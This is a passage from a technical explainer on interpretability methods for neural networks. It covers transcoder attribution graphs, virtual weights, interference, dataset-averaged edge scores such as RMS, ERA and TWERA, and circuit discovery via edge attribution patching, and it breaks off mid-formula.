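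A single backward pass finds all of these edges. It starts from the encoder vector $(2, 1)$ at the target and works back through the frozen model. At the target's position, the gradient is $(2, 1)$, and its dot products with the decoder vectors of X and Y are 1 and −1. At the earlier position, which the head reads from, the gradient is $(0, 1)$, and its dot product with Z's decoder vector is 1. Multiplying these by the features' activations gives edges of 3, −2 and 4. The pass treats the MLP outputs as constants, so no gradient flows through intermediate features, and each edge measures only the source's direct effect. Indirect effects appear as paths of several edges.

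Each target still needs its own pass, and with a hundred active features per position, a 20-token prompt has about 2,000 targets. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) analysed the Qwen-3 family of open-weight language models using only the 7,500 most influential features on each prompt. Building a graph took from a few seconds for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter model.

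### Interactions between sources

The nonlinearity has moved from the edges into the nodes. One ReLU feature can compute the AND, with an edge of 1 from each source and a bias of −1. The OR needs two features, $U = \text{ReLU}(s_1 + s_2)$ and $V = \text{ReLU}(s_1 + s_2 - 1)$, and a later target can compute it as $U - V$. When both sources are on, $U$ is 2 and $V$ is 1, so the target receives edges of 2 and −1. Both sources stay in the graph, and the negative edge from $V$ shows that they are redundant. A trained transcoder may not divide the computation this neatly.

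Linear edges also limit what a feature can detect in one step. Suppose that a feature's preactivation $p(x, y)$ is a sum of one term for each number in an addition, and that the feature is active when $p$ is positive. Then

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4),$$

because both sides contain the same four terms. If the feature is active on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A feature that detects every sum of 5 and nothing else therefore needs intermediate features. Ameisen and colleagues found such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. In its graph for 36 + 59, some features respond to a number ending in 6 together with one ending in 9, and feed features for sums ending in 5. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. That is the last digit of 9 + 9, which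 is suggestive, but suppressing the 9 gave 91 rather than 92, and they warn against reading much into the exact digits.

### Virtual weights

When a source and target are at the same position and the route stays in the residual stream, $J$ drops out, apart from the rescaling by normalisation. Dunefsky and colleagues noticed that the edge then splits into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't:

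$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \,(d_s \cdot e_t).$$

The product $d_s \cdot e_t$ is the virtual weight between the two features, and researchers can compute it from the trained weights without running the model. In the example, X has a virtual weight of 1 to the target. Its edge is 3 because its activation is 3, and on a prompt where its activation was 5, the edge would be 5. Z's edge depends on more than a virtual weight and an activation, since it also includes an attention weight of 0.5 that would differ on another prompt. *DifFRACT* calls the whole factor $w_{s\to t}$ a virtual weight, including the frozen attention. The narrower usage is more helpful here because only $d_s \cdot e_t$ stays the same across prompts.

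Dunefsky and colleagues used both parts to work out what a feature in GPT-2 Small detects without reading the text that activates it. They took a prompt on which the feature was strongly active, kept its words hidden, and traced the edges back to features in the first layer. They then multiplied each first-layer feature's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which gives a fixed score for how strongly each token drives that feature. The top-scoring tokens included semicolons, an opening bracket, years such as 1973 and 1967, and full or partial surnames such as "Burnett" and "kowski". They guessed that the original feature detects semicolons inside academic citations, then looked at the examples that activated it most, which included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

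A large virtual weight doesn't establish a functional connection by itself, since the two features may never be active together.

### Why edges between SAE features are different

Edges between SAE features have no fixed part of this kind. If $y$ is the output of the MLP block between two SAE features with activations $z_s$ and $z_t$, gradient times activation gives

$$z_s\,\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_s}.$$

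The last factor depends on the slope of each neuron in the block, so it changes with the input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that drives some later feature on one prompt. We can't tell from the SAE edge whether a feature for English surnames would drive the same later feature on another prompt, or whether the Polish feature always does. With transcoders, we can compare the two features' virtual weights. Averaging SAE edges over many prompts gives a more general number but loses the detail on each prompt.

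One advantage of SAEs over transcoders is that the gradient between SAE features passes through the model's own MLP block, so it uses the block's true derivative at that input. A transcoder edge depends on a learned approximation of the block, which can have small reconstruction errors and still compute its output differently.

### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

The transcoders of Dunefsky and colleagues are per-layer: each feature contributes to the output of its own MLP block and no other. Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and for every later one. The reconstruction of layer $\ell$'s MLP output is

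$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a_{\ell'},$$

where $a_{\ell'}$ lists the activations of the features at layer $\ell'$. An edge now adds up the contributions of all the decoder vectors between the source and the target, and so does a virtual weight.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the graphs, because models often amplify the same information in one layer after another. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer graph collapsed into features in layer 1. For an analogy of this kind, the average path from input to output had 3.7 steps with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with cross-layer ones. Cross-layer transcoders also leave less unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a replacement score, the share of the influence on the output that originates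 in the prompt's tokens rather than in error nodes. For one representative prompt, the score rose from 0.37 to 0.61.

The shorter cross-layer graph can be misleading, though. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this reinforcement. If it also happens in the original model, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism.

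Cross-layer transcoders are also larger than per-layer ones. In a model with L layers, they have roughly L/2 times as many decoder parameters for the same number of features, or about nine times as many in an 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google, would take about 3,800 hours on an Nvidia H100 processor. With equal training compute, they found cross-layer transcoders better than per-layer ones on some measures and about as good on others. Hanna and Ameisen used per-layer transcoders for Qwen-3, and note that cross-layer ones take more compute to train and more memory to run.

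*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) improves the design by sharing the budget of active features across layers instead of fixing it for each one. It reports a replacement score of 0.617 on 100 prompts, compared with 0.577 for fixed budgets with the same number of active features.

### How a model completes an acronym

Ameisen and colleagues demonstrate the method on their 18-layer model with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model can't have memorised the answer.

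The graph has three main paths, starting at the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word connect to features that promote its first letter in the right place in the acronym. These connect to features that promote "DAG" as a whole, which connect to the output. Attention heads carry the information from the words to the final position. Other features, active when the text is in the middle of an acronym, also contribute to the output. "National" has little influence, even though the model has to account for the N already there. The researchers suspect that the word acts mainly by changing where the heads attend, which the graph doesn't show because it treats attention patterns as fixed.

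The researchers drew this simplified picture by hand. For example, they grouped three features that respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, because all three have positive edges to the same later features. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

The researchers then tested the paths in the original model by flipping the sign of every activation in a group, with the attention patterns still frozen. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its first letter. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features that promote "DA" as the first two letters, which matches the graph. Suppressing other groups at this strength had little effect. The group that promotes A as the second letter contains only one feature, and it affected the output only when they set it to −5 times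 its original value.

These results are weaker evidence than they may seem. Ameisen and colleagues explain that, with attention frozen, a direct edge is almost bound to pass such a test, because the intervention adds the same decoder vector along the same linear routes that define the edge. Effects further along the path are more informative, such as whether suppressing "Digital" changes the output through the letter features. The results also depend on the strength of the interventions. Setting features to zero often wasn't enough to change the prediction, possibly because the features capture only part of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues also chose, for each group of features, the range of layers that gave the largest effect on the output.

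Hanna and Ameisen tested an indirect path more carefully. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-3 continues with "an". In the graph for this prompt, features for "accountant" feed into features that promote "an". Multiplying features like those for "accountant" by five, on examples where the models had wrongly chosen "a", made "an" much more likely. When they repeated this with all other features frozen, so only the direct edges could act, the effect was much weaker and hurt as often as it helped. Most of the influence therefore went through intermediate features, as the graph indicates.

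### Tools and other kinds of model

Researchers outside the large companies can now build these graphs. The open-source library circuit-tracer computes and prunes them and runs interventions, and the Neuronpedia website lets users browse features and graphs. Training the transcoders is harder. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released a library that trains them and passes the result to circuit-tracer. They trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. Compression reduced the storage needed for the model's activations from about 20 terabytes to about 4. They report replacement scores of around 0.8, but scores from different models and prompts aren't directly comparable.

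Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, extended the method to images. They used the same edge formula on Gemma 3 4B, which turns each image into 256 tokens and processes them alongside the text. They claim that their interventions prove the circuits causal, but they ran them on the model with its MLP blocks replaced by transcoders and judged the results qualitatively. These interventions test the replacement model and don't show whether the original works the same way.

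*DifFRACT* extends the method to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise over several steps. In FLUX.1[schnell], image and text tokens have separate MLP blocks but share attention, so freezing the attention patterns gives exact edges between text features and image features in both directions. Each graph explains one feature at one position and one denoising step, and takes about 40 minutes to compute on an H100. The interventions run during actual generation, with a transcoder replacing only the MLP block that contains the feature. In ten of the experiments, annotators compared images without knowing which came from an intervention. Intervening on features chosen from the graph corrected the colour the model usually gives an object more often than intervening on the target feature alone.

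Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, use the same kind of edge to study how image encoders recognise concepts such as "angry" from cues such as fire. Their edges are estimates rather than exact attributions, because they assume that features combine approximately additively and approximate normalisation as a linear rescaling.

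### What the exactness covers

The edges are exact only for the linearised replacement model on one prompt. That model holds fixed the attention patterns, the normalisation denominators, and the part of each MLP's output that the transcoder missed. In the original model, removing a feature can change all three.

Normalisation alone can reverse the sign of an effect. In the example with X, Y and Z, the stream at the target is $(3.5, -1.5)$. Suppose the model divides it by its length, 3.81, before applying the target's encoder vector. Ignoring the bias, the preactivation is $5.5 / 3.81 = 1.44$ and X's edge is $3 / 3.81 = 0.79$, so according to the graph, removing X should lower the preactivation to 0.66. But removing X changes the stream to $(0.5, 1.5)$, whose length is 1.58, so the preactivation rises to $2.5 / 1.58 = 1.58$, even though X's edge is positive and computed exactly. The two-dimensional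 example exaggerates the problem. In a real model, one feature is usually a small part of a stream with thousands of dimensions, so removing it changes the length far less.

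## Averaging over data, and what a large average shows

An attribution graph describes a single prompt, and an edge in it might not matter on any other prompt, even if the edge is exact. To find connections that a network relies on generally, researchers score each pair of features on thousands or millions of inputs, combine the scores into one number per pair, and treat a large number as evidence that the source feature drives the target feature.

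### The inference and its assumptions

Researchers infer from a large average attribution from $s$ to $t$ that changing $s$ would change $t$ on inputs the model actually receives. When they discard an edge, they also assume that a small average means the connection doesn't matter. Either inference can be wrong while the other is right. If the average is large for an unconnected pair, the graph gains a false edge, which a later ablation can expose. But researchers seldom test edges they have discarded, so they can miss a real connection whose average was small.

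Both inferences assume that the features are the right units, that the score tracks the effect of an intervention, that the average keeps what matters, and that the data include the cases of interest.

Averaging can make a strong connection look weak when the transcoder splits one concept into many features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active on all of them. Features seemed to become more specific as the transcoder grew. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to a target on every input, but the transcoder has split it into 100 features, each active on 1% of inputs. Each feature's edge to the target then has a mean of only 0.01.

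Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another, including indirect paths through the graph, with the effect of ablating the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. This is good evidence that the score tracks interventions in graphs of single prompts, but many individual scores could still be wrong. Averaging removes only the errors that vary from input to input. For example, if both sources of an OR target are on in every input, ablating either one alone has an effect of 0 on every input, so its average effect is also 0.

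More varied data can make the edge visible again. If each source is on half the time, independently of the other, the first source is on alone in a quarter of inputs. Ablating it lowers the target by 1 in those inputs, so its mean ablation effect is 0.25. But the AND target gives the same mean, because both sources are on in a quarter of inputs and ablating the first lowers the target by 1 there too.

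The result also depends, more simply, on which examples are included. In the earlier example about parents and cars, the edge from B to P looked negligible because B never acted alone in any sentence in the dataset.

### Mean, mean absolute value and RMS

The three common averages of an attribution $A$ over a dataset are the plain mean $\mathbb{E}[A]$, the mean absolute value $\mathbb{E}[|A|]$ and the root mean square (RMS), $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[A^2]}$. They can rank the same edges differently.

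| Attributions over the dataset | Mean | Mean absolute value | RMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and −1 alternately | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 on one input in 10,000, otherwise 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 on every input | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 on every input, with a zero baseline | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same source, with a mean baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plain mean misses the first edge. The other two averages detect it, but they don't show that its sign changes or whether an edge excites or inhibits its target.

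The mean absolute value and the RMS rank the edges in the second and third rows differently. By the mean absolute value, the weak constant edge is 50 times as strong as the rare one. By RMS, the rare edge is twice as strong as the constant one, because squaring gives large attributions more weight. RMS can still rank an edge below the constant one if it is rare enough. An attribution of 10 has to occur on at least one input in 40,000 to match a constant 0.05 by RMS, and on at least one in 200 by the mean absolute value.

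The last two rows describe one source with two baselines. The squared RMS is the squared mean plus the variance, so RMS mixes a source's average contribution with how much that contribution varies. For a linear edge, measuring the source from its mean removes the average and leaves only the variation. Either baseline can be right. Ablating the source to zero would change the target on every input, so the connection is functional in one sense, but the source acts like a bias and can't explain why the target is higher on one input than another.

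Cancellation also affects some features less than others. A transcoder feature's activation is never negative and its virtual weight to a given target is fixed, so its contributions to that target straight through the residual stream always have the same sign, and their plain mean and mean absolute value agree up to sign. Contributions through attention heads can change sign from one input to the next, as can contributions from any direction whose activation can be negative.

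### Why Bushnaq and colleagues chose RMS

Bushnaq and colleagues needed a single strength for every pair of features in adjacent layers, so that they could draw an interaction graph of a whole network. They compute integrated gradients on each input and combine them as

$$E_{s\to t} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|\,T}\sum_{x\in D}\sum_{p=1}^{T}\Big(\sum_{q=1}^{T} A_{s,q\,\to\, t,p}(x)\Big)^{2}},$$

where $D$ is the dataset, $T$ is the number of tokens in each input, $q$ is the source's token position and $p$ the target's. They describe RMS as the simplest option after a plain sum, which they rejected because positive and negative attributions would cancel, and they leave other averages to future work. The formula doesn't prevent all cancellation. It adds up the source's contributions from different positions before squaring, so contributions of 3 from one word and −3 from another count as nothing.

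Apollo Research reports that the team first tried a more principled approach, applying integrated gradients to the dataset as a whole. They measured the overall size of the target function and attributed that size to the source functions. They abandoned this approach after finding counterexamples, including cases of cancellation.

For example, let $t = s_1 + s_2$, where $s_1$ is always 1 and $s_2$ alternates between 0 and −2, so the target $t$ alternates between 1 and −1. If we measure the target's size by its mean square, which is 1, integrated gradients credit each source with the average of its activation times the target. This is $(1 - 1)/2 = 0$ for $s_1$ and $(0 + 2)/2 = 1$ for $s_2$. The credits sum to 1, as completeness requires, but $s_1$ gets no credit even though removing it would change the target on every input.

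Taking the RMS of the attributions on single inputs gives 1 for $s_1$ and about 1.41 for $s_2$. Both edges are now visible, but the scores sum to 2.41, while the target's own RMS is 1. Apollo Research acknowledges that the average no longer satisfies completeness, even when the score on each input does. The scores still rank edges from strong to weak, but one can't read an edge's score as a share of its target or follow a fixed amount of credit back through several layers.

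Doubling the scale of a target feature's activation doubles every edge into it, so even the ranking of edges into different targets depends on the features' arbitrary units. Using a single cut-off for the whole graph therefore requires a rule for scaling the features, such as dividing each target's activation by its RMS. Bushnaq and colleagues scale their features by how much they matter to the next layer.

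Apollo Research says that the RMS average seems workable in practice. The team reports that, with good choices of features such as their own Local Interaction Basis, they found no case where the average missed a source that was obviously important for a target. This doesn't show that every large average marks a functional connection. The claim is also hard to refute, since one could always blame a missed edge on a poor choice of features.

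### One input or a whole dataset

A commenter on Apollo Research's post questioned whether to average at all. The commenter argued that some phenomena are specific to particular cases, so looking only for what generalises loses a lot of information. A detailed account of one input also helps with debugging and noticing exceptions, and it gives even researchers who want general patterns more to generalise from.

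The researchers replied that if you ask which directions in a layer matter for a single input, the answer is trivially the direction of its activation vector. Every input would then have its own "feature", which they call clearly nonsense. Only a dataset can show that the network reuses a small set of directions on many inputs.

The reply is sound for their own method, which chooses the features and the edges from the same data. It is weaker when the features are already fixed. The graph for the acronym prompt used features that a transcoder had already learned from a large dataset, and it was informative even though it described only one input. The dataset was still needed to train the transcoder, but not to average the edges.

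The researchers also defended averaging by saying that they only wanted to know how strongly two features interact, so that they could find modules. In their view, averaging loses information about what an interaction does but not necessarily about its strength. The threshold has to be low enough to keep an edge that makes a sizeable difference on only a few inputs, which may mean setting it very low. For example, an attribution of 10 on five inputs in a million, and zero on the rest, gives an RMS of 0.022. A threshold low enough to keep that edge also keeps every edge with a steady attribution of 0.022. Recording each edge's largest attribution, or the number of inputs on which its attribution is large, would distinguish the two cases and requires little extra computation.

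A low threshold doesn't recover information lost in averaging. If A contributes 1 to a target on half the inputs and B contributes 1 on the other half, both edges have a mean of 0.5. They have the same means if A and B each contribute 0.5 on every input, which is a different mechanism. An averaged graph can also contain paths that the network never uses. Suppose A activates M in legal text, and M activates P in recipes, where something other than A has activated M. Both edges are strong on average, so the graph shows a path from A through M to P, although no input uses both steps.

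One compromise is to group the inputs before looking for general patterns. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) samples 100 inputs across the range of a feature's activation and lists the earlier features and attention heads that contribute strongly on each. It clusters the inputs whose lists overlap, so that a feature with two different causes gets two descriptions instead of one average. It drops contributors that appear on too few of the inputs, so it still discards mechanisms that occur only once.

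### Interference between virtual weights

Dunefsky and colleagues showed that, with transcoders, an edge through the residual stream is the source feature's activation times a fixed virtual weight. In principle, one could therefore read the connections from the weights alone, without averaging over data. The obstacle is interference, which means that some virtual weights are large even though the features they connect have no effect on each other on any input the model meets.

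Superposition causes interference. When a layer has far more features than dimensions, the feature directions can't all be perpendicular, so almost every source has some virtual weight to almost every later target. Two random unit vectors in a 256-dimensional space typically have a dot product with a magnitude of around 0.06, and among ten million random pairs the largest is around 0.3. A network with millions of features has trillions of pairs, so chance alone will produce some weights that look important.

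Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with a feature in their 18-layer model that promotes the names of games. Many of the features with the largest virtual weights to or from it were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games, so the researchers tried two remedies.

The first was to study a narrow domain. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 prompts that ask for the sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, kept only the features active on at least ten of them, and looked at the virtual weights between those features. Most of the edges now made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" fed features that promote a number ending in 5. Narrowing the domain works because it removes most of the pairs of features that are never active together, but the researcher must be able to enumerate the domain.

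### Weighting by co-activation

The second remedy multiplies each virtual weight $V_{st}$ by a statistic of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. The simpler version is the expected residual attribution (ERA):

$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(a_t > 0)\,a_s\big]\,V_{st}.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is therefore the average edge from $s$ to $t$ at the same token position, over only the tokens where the target is active. It leaves out everything that travels through attention.

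The target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) gives more weight to tokens on which the target is strongly active:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}.$$

Ameisen and colleagues introduced the target-weighted average because weak activations often mix several meanings. Suppose a target has activation 9 on one token and 1 on nine others, and the source has activation 1 on the first token and 0 on the rest. The source's ordinary average over these ten tokens is 0.1, while its target-weighted average is $9/18 = 0.5$.

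Sorting the game feature's connections by TWERA put many more interpretable ones at the top. Sensible connections remained from the original list, such as one to a feature for Ultimate frisbee, and many unrelated concepts dropped out. Four invented sources illustrate how both corrections can go wrong. In the example, the target is active on 10% of tokens, always with activation 1.

| Source | Virtual weight | When the source is active | ERA | TWERA |
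|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 5 | Never together with the target | 0 | 0 |
| Specific | 1 | Activation 1 on 1% of the target's active tokens | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Common | 0.01 | Activation 20 on all of the target's active tokens | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Silencing | −5 | Activation 2 on tokens where the target would otherwise be active | 0 | 0 |

The corrections remove the unrelated source as intended, but they give the common source a value 20 times that of the specific one, even though its virtual weight is 100 times smaller. Ameisen and colleagues found in practice that many extremely small virtual weights had strong TWERA values, which means that TWERA does more than filter out interference. The common source really does contribute 0.2 each time, so its high rank is not simply a mistake. But if it is active on nearly every token, that contribution is almost constant and does little to explain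 what makes the target fire. Taking the RMS of the same contributions instead of the mean would reduce the common source's lead from 20-fold to twofold.

The silencing source has the opposite problem. Suppose the target's preactivation would be 4 without it. The source contributes $2 \times (-5) = -10$, which lowers the preactivation to −6 and the activation to 0. The source and target are therefore never active together, so both scores are 0, just as for the unrelated source. A weaker inhibitor that contributed −3 would leave the target at 1 and get a negative score, so stronger inhibition can bring the score to 0. Dropping the condition that the target be active would restore the edge, but it would also bring back interference whenever an unrelated source is active.

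The scores also depend on the mixture of data. Suppose a source has activation 2 on Python tokens and 0 elsewhere, and a virtual weight of 1 connects it to a target that is active on every Python token and on 10% of other tokens. If Python makes up 1% of the dataset, TWERA is about 0.18. If Python makes up half, TWERA is about 1.8, although the network is the same.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues object to TWERA's dependence on the dataset and return to the raw weights. They treat a virtual weight as meaningful only if it is at least three standard deviations from the average for connections between features. In a layer with 16,000 features whose weights to a target follow a normal distribution, about 22 would pass on the positive side by chance, so passing the cut-off is weak evidence on its own. They therefore use the weights that pass to collect words that might activate a feature, and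 keep a word only if the feature is active when the model processes it. This check suits features that respond to particular words whatever the context, but it can't confirm connections that work only in certain contexts, where averaging over data would be most useful.

### Interference in a toy model

Judging these corrections requires knowing which weights are real. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, built small networks where this was known. They chose a sparse matrix $A$ linking 128 input features to 128 outputs, generated data from $y = \text{ReLU}(Ax - 0.1)$, and trained a network to reproduce the outputs. The network had to compress the inputs into 16 dimensions, which put the features into superposition. Multiplying its two weight matrices gives 16,384 virtual weights, which they could compare with $A$.

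They consider two definitions of interference. The first defines it as the difference between a network's virtual weights and the ideal weights it would have without the compression. The second defines an interference weight as one whose removal does not increase the loss (the network's error on its training task). Only the first can split a single weight into a real part and noise, because the second classifies each whole weight as either interference or not.

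In a simpler version of the toy model, the real weights were visibly larger than the interference weights, and only the real weights agreed between two networks trained from different random starts. In the version with the matrix $A$, real and interference weights overlapped in size, as they appear to do in language models, so no size cutoff could separate them.

Ablating every weight to measure its effect on the loss is easy for 16,384 weights but impractical for the trillions of feature pairs in a large transcoder. Olah and colleagues therefore tested four measures that need less computation: the weight's size, expected attribution, target-weighted attribution, and how often the two features are active together. They judged the results promising when they scored each measure by how much of the total benefit to the loss it captured, rather than by how many of the real weights it found. Missing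 a real weight matters little if that weight barely affects the loss. They present all of this as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it.

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the toy model but froze the matrix that compresses the inputs. They compared the four measures that take little compute with expected gradients, which estimates integrated gradients from random points along the path, and with a learned mask. The mask trains a score for each weight so that the network performs well when it keeps only the top-scoring weights, however many it keeps. Expected gradients and the mask both did far better than ERA, TWERA and co-activation frequency at finding the weights that matter. The mask also ranked the harmful weights so low that the network had a lower loss without them than with all its weights.

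This result clearly counts against the co-activation measures in the toy model, but the comparison favors the mask. The mask is trained directly on the loss, which the tests also measure, whereas ERA and TWERA use only the activations of one source and one target. They therefore can't show whether a change in the target affects the output.

### Interference in a trained transformer

In *Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a network trained on real text. They used a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and replaced its MLP block with a transcoder, adding back the reconstruction error. They wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits, about 331 million in all.

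They measured two properties of each weight. Its helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they ablate it, so harmful weights have negative helpfulness. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the weight changes the output probabilities, for better or worse. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of a token with probability $p$, the effectiveness is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p(1-p)\big].$$

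This is half the mean squared attribution, with each input weighted by $p(1-p)$, which is close to zero when the model already considers the token almost impossible or almost certain. A contribution of 5 to a token with a probability of one in a million scores about 0.00001, while a contribution of 1 to a token with a probability of 20% scores 0.08.

The main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the token "IN" comes before the final "E". The largest virtual weight from "IN" to any logit promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth that of the best weights from "IN", so sorting by effectiveness moves it far down the list, and "E" rises to second place. The largest weights are sometimes helpful, as with a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights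 were to the first bytes of Chinese characters.

A large contribution can also disappear because another route cancels it, as happened with another feature, which was active on line breaks in code. Its largest positive input weights came from the token's position in the text. But position also reached the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost exactly offset each other, with a slope of −0.99. A researcher who scored only the direct route would have found a strong edge from position, although position had little effect on when the feature fired.

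Turner and colleagues regard ERA and TWERA as stand-ins for effectiveness and report that a modified version of expected attribution gives similar results. One of their improvements accounts for silencing by recomputing the target's activation without the source's contribution, rather than counting only tokens on which the target is active. In the example above, removing that contribution raises the preactivation from −6 to 4, so the silencing source scores −4 instead of 0. An unrelated source still scores zero if the target would be inactive with or without it.

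A high effectiveness score was mostly good evidence that a weight was helpful. In a sample of 1,111 weights, only helpful ones reached the highest scores, and within each type of weight, the most effective helpful one was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. In the middle of the range, effectiveness could not separate helpful weights from harmful ones.

Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss, initially 3.38, by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. The remaining 15% still amounts to about 50 million weights, used to describe a network with 2.9 million parameters. In a larger sample, nearly half of all weights were helpful on average, though most only slightly. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take an estimated 2.4% of the weights, and keeping 99% would take 13.6%. These estimates ignore the effects of removing many weights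 at once.

Turner and colleagues conclude that improving the score further would help little and that researchers should look for better features instead. This seems to conflict with the results of Arora, Acharya and colleagues, whose toy model showed large gains from better scores. But only about 200 of that model's 16,384 possible weights were real, so a good score could find a sparse answer. Nobody knows whether the language model has such an answer in terms of tokens and transcoder features. If it doesn't, the first assumption, that the features are the right units, is wrong, and no way of averaging the attributions will fix that.

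## Selecting the subgraph behind one behaviour

A map of every connection in a language model may never be sparse enough to read. Researchers more often start from one behaviour, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after a plural subject, and look for the connections behind it. In an averaged graph, an edge is strong if its source contributes a lot to its target. In a circuit for one behaviour, that contribution must also affect the output, so the circuit excludes a connection that the model uses all the time if it doesn't affect the choice of verb.

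### Edge attribution patching

Syed and colleagues treat the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks. Each node adds its output to the residual stream, so it has an edge to every later node that reads from the stream. Their method, edge attribution patching, finds a circuit in four steps:

1. Write pairs of prompts that differ only in what decides the behaviour. For agreement, the clean prompt could be "The teachers" and the corrupted prompt "The teacher".
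2. Choose a metric, which is a single number computed from the model's output, such as the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".
3. Estimate how much the metric would change if the target received the source's output from the corrupted prompt instead of the clean one.
4. Average the absolute value of this estimate over all the pairs and keep the $k$ edges with the highest averages.

The estimate in step 3 is a form of attribution patching. If $u$ is the source's output and $x_v$ is the target's input, the score is

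$$S_{u\to v} = \left|\,(u_{\text{corr}} - u_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_v}\right|,$$

where $L$ is the metric and the gradient comes from the clean prompt. Suppose the source's output changes by $(-1, 2)$ between the prompts and the gradient is $(3, 0.5)$. The estimated change in the metric is $-3 + 1 = -2$, so the edge scores 2. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to score every edge, because all the edges share a single target, the metric.

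This score doesn't work with some metrics, such as the commonly used KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from the original ones. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can't be negative, so its slope at the clean prompt is zero and every edge scores zero. Syed and colleagues therefore use metrics such as the difference between two logits.

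Syed and colleagues tested the method on three behaviours whose circuits other researchers had already worked out by hand: naming the right person at the end of a sentence, completing the documentation of a Python function, and completing a range of dates with a later year. On two of the three, it recovered the known edges better than ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), an earlier method that removes edges one at a time by actual patching. ACDC with the KL divergence did better on the third. They point out that the hand-made circuits are imperfect, so a method can score lower for finding a real edge that people had missed.

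The individual scores were poor estimates of the effects of real patches, accounting for only 27% of the variance on the Python task. Ranking edges by score evidently still found many of the right ones. Syed and colleagues recommend using the scores to discard most edges and then running ACDC on the rest, which gave better results on this task than the scores alone.

The integrated-gradients version changes only the slope in step 3. It averages the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted activations instead of taking it at the clean end. Suppose the metric grows with the square of the distance from the clean activations, as the KL divergence roughly does for small changes, and reaches 1 at a full patch. The slope at the clean end is 0, but the average of the slopes at 0, 0.1 and so on up to 0.9 of the way is 0.9, which is close enough to 1 to make the KL divergence usable.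 Averaging takes more computation. With ten points, interpolating between the two prompts' embeddings and letting the rest of the network follow takes ten backward passes for all the edges together, while interpolating each layer's activations separately takes ten passes per layer.

With either version, keeping the top $k$ edges can leave some edges with no path to the output. For example, the edge from head A to head B may be kept while none of B's outgoing edges are, so the circuit can't carry A's contribution through B to the output. A greedy construction avoids this by starting from the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already in the circuit. Every edge then lies on a path to the output. However, this method can leave out a strong edge because the next edge on its path has a low score.

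### Sparse feature circuits

Heads and MLP blocks are polysemantic, so Marks and colleagues use SAE features as nodes instead. They train or download SAEs for the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream at each layer, and rewrite each activation vector as a sum of features plus an error term. Each feature and error term at each token position becomes a node.

They first score each node by estimating how much the metric would change if the node took its value from the other prompt in the pair. A plain gradient gave accurate estimates for most nodes but underestimated the effects of the first MLP block and the early residual stream, so they use integrated gradients. They then average each node's score over the dataset and keep the node if the absolute value of the average exceeds a threshold $T_N$. Opposite effects on different examples can cancel in this average. Syed and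 colleagues avoid this by taking absolute values before averaging.

The next step is to score the edges between nodes. For an edge from an upstream node $u$ to a downstream node $d$, with metric $m$, the score is

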